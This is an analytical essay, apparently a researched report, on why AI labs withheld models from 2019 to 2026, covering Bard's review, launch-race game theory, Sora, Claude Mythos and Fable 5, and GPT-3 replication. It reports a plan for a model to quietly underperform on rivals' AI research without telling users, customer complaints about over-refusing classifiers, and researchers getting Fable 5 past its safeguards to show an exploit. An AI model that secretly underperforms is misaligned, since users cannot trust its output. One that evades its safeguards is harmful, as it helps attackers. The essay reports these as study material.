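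Google changed its policy. Nico Grant reported in the New York Times in January 2023 that the company had created a "green lane" to get faster approval from the staff who check AI products for fairness and ethics. In an internal presentation, Google also said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. In April, Grant and Karen Weise reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, and that Jen Gennai, who ran the reviews, had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed more risks. She also said that it wasn't up to the reviewers to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment.

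The presentation is the best evidence that ChatGPT lowered a rival's standards, because Google wrote it at the time and for its own use. The dispute over Bard's review is harder to judge from outside, although Gennai conceded in reply that the reviewers could not stop the launch. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, called the competition "a race to the bottom", which is a reasonable description of what happened to reviews at Google in early 2023.

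### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a lab has a chatbot it could release. If it launches, it expects the chatbot's mistakes to do harm R to its reputation. If it waits, there is a probability p that a rival launches first, and being second would do it harm L. The lab withholds the chatbot until the expected harm from waiting, p × L, is greater than R.

If R is 10 and L is 40, in the same unit, the lab will wait as long as it thinks the chance of a rival launch is below 25%. At 10%, it expects to lose 4 by waiting and 10 by launching, so it waits. At 30%, it expects to lose 12 by waiting and still 10 by launching, so it launches, even if the chatbot has not improved.

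ChatGPT's launch raised p to 1 for every other lab. On the same numbers, a rival would now lose 40 by waiting and still lose 10 by launching. The launch may also have reduced R. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written within days of ChatGPT's release, predicted that OpenAI would take criticism that Google would otherwise have faced, and that ChatGPT's errors would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots in general. If this halved R to 5, a lab in the situation before ChatGPT would have launched at any p above 12.5%.

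But a rival's launch makes part of L unavoidable. Google was already second in December 2022, so launching quickly could prevent only the further losses from staying out of the market. If those losses were a quarter of L, or 10, Google would have been indifferent between launching and waiting with R at 10, and would have launched with R at 5. The fall in R may therefore have mattered as much as the rise in p.

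The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value suggests that R did not fall as far as TheWrap expected. Investors were now comparing Google's chatbot with a popular competitor, and they punished one wrong answer severely. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks later. It must have thought that waiting would do even more harm, perhaps because having no chatbot had also become embarrassing.

OpenAI's R was smaller from the start. Most people had never heard of the company, it had labelled ChatGPT a preview, and it expected few users to see the mistakes. If R was 4 and L was 40, a 10% chance of being second was enough to justify a launch, and a rumour could easily have convinced OpenAI that the chance was that high. L was large even though OpenAI expected few users, because its executives reportedly feared that a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 came out. Launching ChatGPT was a low-risk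 way to protect the attention they expected for GPT-4.

### Prisoner's dilemma or waiting game?

In the prisoner's dilemma, to which Amodei compared his own decision, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists also study a more hopeful case, often called an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Applied to chatbots, this is a game in which each lab waits if the others wait. The numbers below show how much one lab values each outcome, with 4 the best:

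| Outcome for the lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs wait | 3 | 4 |
| It launches and its rival waits | 4 | 3 |
| Both launch | 2 | 2 |
| It waits and its rival launches | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the lab does better by launching whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the rival waits, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival launches. In the assurance game, the lab does best to match its rival. If the rival launches with probability p, waiting has an average payoff of 4 − 3p and launching has 3 − p, so the lab should wait if p is below one half.

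The rule with p, L and R describes an assurance game whenever L is greater than R. The lab launches at p = 1 but waits at p = 0, because there it would lose R and gain nothing by launching. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if R were negative, meaning that the benefits of being first outweighed any embarrassment. The lab would then launch no matter how unlikely it thought a rival was to launch.

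Google fits the assurance game well. It kept its chatbots from the public for almost three years, while no rival had a popular one, then opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Its employees had argued for a release throughout, so the new factor was the competition.

OpenAI's situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Going first brought it feedback, customers and investors, and it had sold access to GPT-3 even when no competitor was forcing it to. The comparison is imperfect, because a lab that always gained by launching would not have shelved its chatbot in the autumn. Until it began to worry about rivals, OpenAI seems to have seen little benefit in either launching ChatGPT or withholding it.

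Anthropic's behavior is harder to explain, because a company with the ordinary commercial payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would have launched Claude in the summer of 2022. Anthropic waited while others waited and launched after OpenAI had, as a lab would in an assurance game. Adding a term C for the harm of starting a race could reconcile this with Amodei's description. The lab then waits while p × L is less than R + C. With C at 20 and the other numbers as before, Anthropic would have waited until it thought a rival launch 75% likely. After ChatGPT launched, the race had already started, so C fell to almost nothing as p rose to 1. This explanation is hard to test because only Anthropic could observe the concern that C represents, and a company that wasn't ready would have behaved the same way.

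The two games need different remedies. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to remove the prisoner's dilemma from the industry, because the market rewarded companies for taking risks. That requires changing the payoffs, for instance with rules that penalise launching without adequate testing. In an assurance game, each lab will wait if it has good reason to believe that the others are waiting. In 2022 the labs had only rumours about one another. If The Atlantic's sources are right, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot but not that Anthropic had decided to keep it private, so it reacted to Claude much as it would have if Anthropic had been about to launch.

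## Withheld models after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

After Google and Anthropic opened chatbots in March 2023, competition made it hard for a frontier lab to keep an ordinary chatbot private for years because it might embarrass the company, as Google had done with LaMDA, and that practice ended. Labs still held back products that could cause specific kinds of harm, and in 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public for four months, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

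### Voice Engine and Sora

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI published samples from Voice Engine, a program that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices, so it withheld only the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice. It gave that ability to a few partners, including an educational software company and a maker of communication aids for people who cannot speak. OpenAI required them to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

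OpenAI feared impersonation, especially in an election year. That January, New Hampshire voters had received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI also urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice, which suggests it wanted the delay to give others time to prepare. It set no release date, and a year later it still had not opened the tool to the public. But as with image generators, people could use a competitor's product, since the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since early 2023.

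OpenAI withheld Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, for nearly ten months. It showed the model on 15 February 2024 and gave access to testers looking for harmful uses and to some artists and film-makers. In October, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that the company still had to improve the model, prevent impersonation and other harms, and find enough computing power. OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, though not in Britain or the European Union.

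All three reasons are believable. The released version was much faster than the one from February, yet OpenAI still had to suspend new registrations on launch day because of demand. OpenAI also let only a small group of users upload pictures of people at first. Although Runway and Luma AI had opened comparable video generators that summer, OpenAI waited months longer. A rival's launch had hurried Google into releasing Bard, but a video generator mattered less to OpenAI's business than a chatbot did to Google's, and cost far more to run than a chatbot.

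### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The public had already heard of it a few weeks earlier, when Fortune reported on blog posts about the model that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

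Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

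Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it defensively, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but hoped eventually to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

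| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models |
| 7 April | It announces Mythos Preview and shares it with about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | It extends access to about 150 more |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners |
| 12 June | A US government order leads it to suspend both models for everyone |
| 1 July | It restores Fable 5 worldwide |

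Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same happens with suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). Anthropic estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and said it had made the classifiers strict enough to catch many harmless requests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of tasks. None found one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

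Headlines used the phrase "too dangerous to release", as they had for GPT-2, but Anthropic could point to particular flaws that the programs' maintainers had confirmed by fixing them. This was much better evidence than a list of possible misuses. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling. In 2022, by contrast, it had not told the public that Claude existed.

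#### The government's order

Three days after the June release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that older models, including some from its competitors, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

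Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as minor. Still, the order shows that the government could now withdraw a model its maker had judged ready, whereas in 2022 a lab's own executives decided what to withhold.

### What the partners did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch each flaw, which took much longer than finding it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, noted that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of those flaws, about 6%, had confirmed patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

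The 6% figure dates from six weeks after the announcement and covers only open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. It doesn't measure how fast Apple or Microsoft repaired their own products. Even so, it suggests that a head start of a few months helps defenders less than it might seem to if attackers get a comparable model before most of the patches exist. By October, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at cyber exploits, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Defenders had therefore had about six months from the announcement.

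Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) brought in the further 150 organisations only a week before the public release of Fable 5. They had little time to use the model before everyone else had a version of it, but Fable 5 had safeguards, so attackers did not have the same tool.

### Danger, publicity or a shortage of computers

Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs gave Nolan a less flattering explanation for restricting Mythos. He shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the computers to serve so large a model to everyone.

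Prices partly support this. Once the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it wrote. Fable 5, the public version, cost 60% less, at $10 and $50. Even then, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless the company had enough capacity.

But Anthropic chose users by the kind of work they did, which a shortage of computers does not explain. It could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay a high price. In June it kept Mythos 5 restricted while opening Fable 5 to everyone, although the two shared the same underlying model and price. Only the safeguards differed, so fear of misuse is by far the best explanation for restricting Mythos 5. Cost may well have contributed to the original restriction on Mythos Preview.

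The other explanation is publicity. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, thought Glasswing was responsible and also very good for Anthropic's brand, because it would appeal to the security chiefs of large companies. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

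Anthropic had a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. For many such flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it could later prove it had known them in April. Outsiders will eventually be able to check whether Anthropic found the flaws, but not whether another model could have found them too. Schneier's objection about trust is therefore stronger than his claim about Mythos's ability, for which he gave little evidence.

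*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, asked why a company would release a version of such a dangerous model two months after announcing it. Anthropic had partly answered this in April, when it made better safeguards the condition for a release. It also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The essay sympathized with the cynics but accepted that the cautious roll-out might have been justified. Its deeper complaint was that Anthropic sincerely believed in its safety reasons, and that they kept turning out to be good for its business.

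### What Amodei said the delay cost

On 21 October 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at some commercial cost. One was waiting from February until June to make Mythos-class models generally available. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, according to Constantin.

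This is plausible, because four months is a long time to keep a better product off the market when competitors are only months behind. But Amodei gave no estimate in money, and he was writing in the month Anthropic filed its prospectus, when a record of costly caution was useful to him. Anthropic's annualised revenue still grew by more than half between early April and May, while its best model, Mythos, was not on general sale. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, if Anthropic had the computers to run it.

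Amodei's claim is easier to check than his account of Claude in 2022, because Anthropic announced the Mythos restriction while it was in force, named many of the people who had access, and stated what had to change before a wider release. The exception is the first two months, from February to April, for which the main source is Anthropic itself.

### Competition in the autumn of 2026

By the autumn OpenAI was restricting a model for similar reasons. It planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, because the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic was meanwhile loosening its safeguards after customers complained about refusals. The classifiers in its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions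 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions.

Anthropic had promised in June to reduce false alarms, so its looser safeguards could just be more accurate. But both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a model that refuses harmless requests loses customers. According to a September report, Anthropic had considered speeding up a release after Astra. If accurate, that would be a clearer sign that rivals' launches still influenced its timing, but it would not show that Anthropic did so or was willing to skip any tests.

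### The delay announced in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow AI development and said that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

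There was no finished model to release, though some headlines called this a delayed release. The measure goes further than withholding in one respect, because a lab cannot use a model it has not trained. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. That pause is withholding in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic gave no date for ending it.

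*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks would be about half of that lead. The actual setback depends on whether Anthropic could make good use of the idle computers and staff. It was moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders of its capabilities work, to safety and security.

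Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest share sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but it is some evidence that a listed company can announce a delay without losing market value.

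Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months earlier, called the delay a meaningful sacrifice in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) and thought Anthropic deserved a great deal of credit for it. But he had been disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. He argued that employees who believe their company will do more good than its competitors can justify many compromises to keep it ahead.

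### Models that labs keep for themselves

Language models withheld in 2019 or 2022, such as GPT-2 and LaMDA, did little to help their makers build successors because they were bad at programming. The models of 2026 can do much of the work of AI research, so a lab that withholds one from the public can still use it to develop the next.

Suppose a new model makes a lab's research 20% faster and the lab keeps the model to itself for 120 days. The lab does 144 days' work in that time, gaining 24 days on a rival with nothing comparable. Releasing the model at once would remove that advantage by making the rival's research faster too. Withholding can therefore increase the lab's lead while also protecting the public from misuse.

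Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. Weeks before the November essay, it said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Constantin reported that Anthropic would now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. In the example above, this would reduce the gain from 24 days to about 21. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model is used to help build the next, which would reduce the gain to between 6 and 12 days.

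In June Anthropic had tried to restrict other people's use of its model for the same kind of research. It wrote in Fable 5's system card, quoted by Stratechery, that it would make the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models, and would not tell the affected users. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was the danger of speeding up other developers, and it noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. After protests, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so users would know when Opus 4.8 was answering instead, according to Fortune (2026).

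Fear of a race and commercial interest would both lead a company to adopt this rule. A lab worried mainly about speed would also limit its own use of the model, and Anthropic did not announce such a limit until November. One critic quoted by Fortune proposed the reverse, in which the lab with the best model agrees not to use it for frontier research while everyone else has access. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. It would more likely slow it, since rivals could use the best model to overtake its maker, and the maker could keep working with older models.

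Any such rule depends on knowing what a lab does with its models in private. Outsiders could see that Google had not released Imagen, but they cannot see whether Anthropic's researchers wait 14 days before using a new model. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at other companies too. The evaluators would be much better able than the public to check.

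## Whether withholding slowed AI development

A lab can keep a model from the public while using it to build the next one, so withholding does not necessarily slow AI development. Whether it did between 2019 and 2022 depends on what "slowing" means. Withholding may have delayed the public's access to the technology, outside groups' efforts to build their own versions, the leading labs' improvements to their models, or the arrival of investors and new competitors. A lab's decision can delay one of these without delaying the others.

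### How quickly outsiders rebuilt GPT-2

Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, which the Munich student decided not to publish, turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, mostly in April and May. He had never worked with transformers before. Google lent him its specialised chips for free through a research programme, and he trained the model on them for about a week.

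Leahy planned to publish his model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI then helped him test it. In his *Addendum* he reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the next word, which was much worse than GPT-2's 8.6. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI, so the gap came from details of the training, some of which OpenAI had not published. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he chose to stop.

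Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better, although neither had any experience of language modelling. In August 2019 they published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They adapted the code for Grover, a news-writing model, and collected their own training text from pages that Reddit users had recommended. They valued the computing at about $50,000, but Google provided that for free as well.

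OpenAI withheld most of its training text, which prompted the students to publish a substitute that anyone could use to train new models. The substitute stayed in use longer than the students' own model. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

In the same month as the Brown release, Nvidia announced a model of the same kind as GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported that the model predicted the last word correctly in 66.5% of LAMBADA passages, against a previous best of 63.2%. The main difficulty had been that a model this large does not fit in one chip's memory during training. Nvidia's researchers divided each layer's calculations among several chips, which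 had to exchange results only four times per layer in each round of training. They published the code, which later groups used to build models on the scale of GPT-3.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The true number may have been higher, because a company with a private copy had little reason to tell OpenAI. But OpenAI did not publish the groups' scores, and Leahy's case shows how far a supposed replication could fall short, so the number may also have been lower. Either way, other organisations could train such a model by then, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and nearly three months before it released the full version.

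Rebuilding GPT-2 is now very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, a programmer could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with three hours of training, for about $73. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, attributes the saving to better chips, software, training algorithms and data. The cost has fallen by about 60% a year, so withholding a model's weights gives less protection each year, even if nobody leaks them.

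The harms OpenAI feared did not come when it expected either. Jack Clark, who had defended the decision at the time, wrote in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when the harm will come and how severe it will be. A nine-month delay helps only if the harm would have come in those months or if people use the time to prepare for it.

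### The longer wait for an open GPT-3

GPT-3 was far more expensive, and outsiders took much longer to match it. EleutherAI published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021. It took about five weeks to train and was roughly as accurate as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, according to InfoQ (2021). The full GPT-3 was almost 30 times as large as GPT-J. Leahy, by then working with EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that GPT-J was probably about the size of Curie, one of the smaller models OpenAI sold through its API.

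Google again supplied some of the computing. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, found it mysterious that the company was helping people copy GPT-3 without explaining why. Google had announced LaMDA only weeks before and was refusing to let outsiders try it. The free chips probably came from a part of Google that wanted researchers to test and publicise its hardware, so the contradiction may not have reflected any policy. Still, Google's caution about its own chatbots did not extend to a general effort to slow the spread of language models.

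Meta was the first to replicate the full-sized GPT-3, in May 2022. Its OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for the weights. BLOOM followed that summer. The company Hugging Face had started the project, French research agencies paid about €3 million for supercomputer time, and anyone could download the model.

| Withheld model | Later model | Months after announcement | Comparison | Who could get the weights |
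|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Leahy's attempt | 4 | Much worse | Nobody |
| | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | Similar | Anyone |
| | Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model | 6 | Better | Nvidia, though it published the code |
| | OpenAI's own full release | Nearly 9 | The same model | Anyone |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher | 7 | Better | DeepMind |
| | GPT-J | 12 | Similar to a much smaller GPT-3 | Anyone |
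| | OPT-175B | 23 | Slightly worse | Approved researchers |
| | BLOOM | About 25 | Similar in size and design | Anyone |

Rich companies passed GPT-3 about as quickly as they had passed GPT-2. Nvidia took six months to pass GPT-2, and DeepMind took seven to pass GPT-3. Everyone else fell behind, because the wait for a public version rose from six months for GPT-2 to about two years for GPT-3. Withholding the weights therefore widened the gap between the leading labs and other researchers more than it held back OpenAI's main rivals.

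Image generators spread faster still, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion about three months after the Imagen paper.

### Money, skill and secrecy

The lags for GPT-3 come mostly from Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, probably the most detailed evidence on how large language models spread. He spent about 500 hours on it, examined nine models closely, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total.

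He acknowledged that many of his figures are educated guesses, with the top of the likely range often ten times the bottom, and that he could count only models their makers had disclosed. Anthropic's founders, for example, had led the training of GPT-3 and may well have matched it privately in 2021.

The cost of computing was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for the final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta spent only about $6 million in all on its copy, largely because it had newer chips. Skill was the next obstacle, and money could partly replace it. With $10 million for computing, four people with two years' experience between them could probably have rebuilt GPT-3 by 2022. Only the best three to seven labs could have done it with $2 million, which left no money for mistakes.

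Cottier also estimated how much time outsiders lost because particular materials were missing. EleutherAI's later model GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, took perhaps two months longer because no suitable training code was public, and another month because of problems getting enough text. Meta, with more engineers, lost only about two weeks for lack of code. Most of the 23 months before OPT-175B must therefore have had other causes, such as the price of chips and Meta's own priorities. The public lacked an alternative to OpenAI's weights throughout that time, but the lag does not measure how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed Meta.

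OpenAI's GPT-3 paper helped groups copying the model by giving settings they could use, such as the number of layers and how fast the weights should change during training. Cottier thought a full set of such settings would save about 8% of the computing needed for a replication. EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing OpenAI's settings.

In his view, publicity about GPT-3's abilities helped rivals most. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, text and engineers, but they had been slower to realise how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Interest in GPT-3 rose when the paper came out, but it rose most sharply after people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. OpenAI had chosen the API partly to control the model, but its early users also promoted the idea of building one.

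OpenAI seems to have worried about this effect. One of its staff told Toby Shevlane that the lab had deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper, but only by months, which "doesn't really count". OpenAI also wrote the paper to avoid attracting hype. Cottier estimated the deliberate delay at about four months for the GPT-3 paper and nine for the Gopher paper. He thought both delays had probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

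Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on how models improve with size, somebody else would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a likely range of one to 18 months. He separately estimated how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had come, using three methods that gave 25, 2 and 12 months. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, these average about 11 months. The methods disagree so much that the average depends heavily on the weights, but they all suggest that OpenAI's rivals learned something from GPT-3 that they would not have known for at least two months.

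DeepMind is a partial exception. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety there, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". So DeepMind would probably have built Gopher without GPT-3, perhaps a little later.

### What the leading labs did while they withheld

Withholding did not stop the labs from training larger models. By Cottier's best guess, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, a month before it released the full GPT-2. It had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model that surpassed GPT-3, while still keeping LaMDA private. Varshney and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had limited the distribution of GPT-2 but had not agreed to pause its research.

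Labs also went on publishing results that helped one another. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study of how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. It did not release the model from the study, Chinchilla, but the findings were worth a great deal. The number of operations needed to train such a model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. For GPT-3:

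6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

Using DeepMind's results, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would predict text equally well:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³

Anyone who read the paper could therefore match GPT-3 on this measure with a third of the computing, and the resulting model would be much cheaper to run. For a developer with plenty of chips, the paper was probably more useful than GPT-3's weights.

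Varshney and colleagues argue that when researchers compete for the best result on a shared test, each new record gives them a specific and difficult goal, the kind that motivates people most. Google gave other researchers such a goal when it published record scores for Meena and Imagen, even though it kept both models private.

#### Training compute before and after ChatGPT

If withholding had slowed the leading labs, their use of computing power might have grown more slowly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 than afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The growth rate shows no obvious jump after the launch.

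This is evidence against a large slowdown, but it cannot rule out a modest one. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, a six-month delay would mean that models at a given date used about half as much compute as they otherwise would have. Individual models vary far more than that. Meena took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations in January 2020, roughly eleven times what the trend for language models predicted at the time. A factor of ten equals about 18 months of growth, so a delay of a few months would not be detectable among such differences.

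Meena's position also shows that Google was training unusually large models while declining to release them, which a lab that wanted to slow progress would have been unlikely to do.

Training costs had been rising so quickly that the labs could not have stayed on the same trend for long without new investors. The money that came in after ChatGPT may therefore have kept growth from slowing, even though there was no jump. If so, an earlier launch would have brought in the money before the labs needed it most, and might have done little for their models in 2021 or 2022.

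### How a release can speed up rivals

People in AI safety often warn that releasing a model will accelerate the AI race. They can mean several different effects, and withholding the model prevents only some of them.

A release can show that something is possible, and sometimes this is enough to suggest how to do it. When OpenAI offered a model that could insert text into the middle of a passage, an outsider suggested training one simply by moving the middle of each training passage to the end, so that the model learned to write it last. Keeping the weights private does not prevent this kind of reasoning. A lab would have to hide the ability itself, which would work only until someone revealed it.

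Rivals can also use a released model to develop their own. They can fine-tune downloaded weights, or use a hosted model to write code and generate training examples. Withholding a model prevents almost all such use, which matters far more for the models of 2026 than it did for GPT-2.

A popular product brings its maker revenue and convinces investors that rivals could have the same success. A research paper has much less of this effect, as Google found with Meena. Withholding models can therefore considerably reduce the money available for AI development, provided that every lab with a suitable model does it.

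Finally, a release can push a competitor to launch sooner. A lab that brings its next launch forward by, say, three months cannot save much of that time on training, because it needs a model good enough to compete, so it will be tempted to cut testing and product work. The public then gets a less well-tested model earlier, though the lab's research may be no further along. Much of what happened at Google in early 2023 fits this description, since Google already had LaMDA and changed how it reviewed and released the model.

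In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy in March 2023, one participant ranked a lab's options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it in public, and releasing it. By that ranking, Google's approach to LaMDA was the second worst. Anthropic's treatment of Claude was better, but only third best if rumours reached OpenAI.

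### The case that withholding delayed the race

Those who give the labs credit for a delay need four premises:

1. Before November 2022, at least one lab had a chatbot that could have become about as popular as ChatGPT.
2. The lab would have launched it if it had not chosen to hold back.
3. The launch would have brought in investors and competitors, as ChatGPT's did.
4. More money and more competitors make AI development faster.

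The first premise is fairly safe for Claude in the summer of 2022 but doubtful for LaMDA in 2021, which still got simple sums wrong. The second is partly true of both Anthropic and Google. Google's executives refused repeated requests to release a chatbot, while Anthropic was reluctant to release one but also poorly prepared. Until November 2022, OpenAI also discouraged its customers from building open-ended products on its models, so they could not easily have launched something like ChatGPT themselves.

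The fourth premise is plausible over several years, though the effect is hard to find in the figures for computing. The third premise is the weakest, because Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica did not set off a rush of investment in 2022, and users might not have liked an early version of LaMDA any better.

The best reply to the whole argument is that if Google had released a poor chatbot in 2021 and had to withdraw it, investors and executives might have been more sceptical of the technology for years afterwards. By waiting until its methods were better, the industry may have made the first successful launch more impressive and the race that followed more intense. In that case, withholding delayed investment by less than it appears, and might even have brought it forward.
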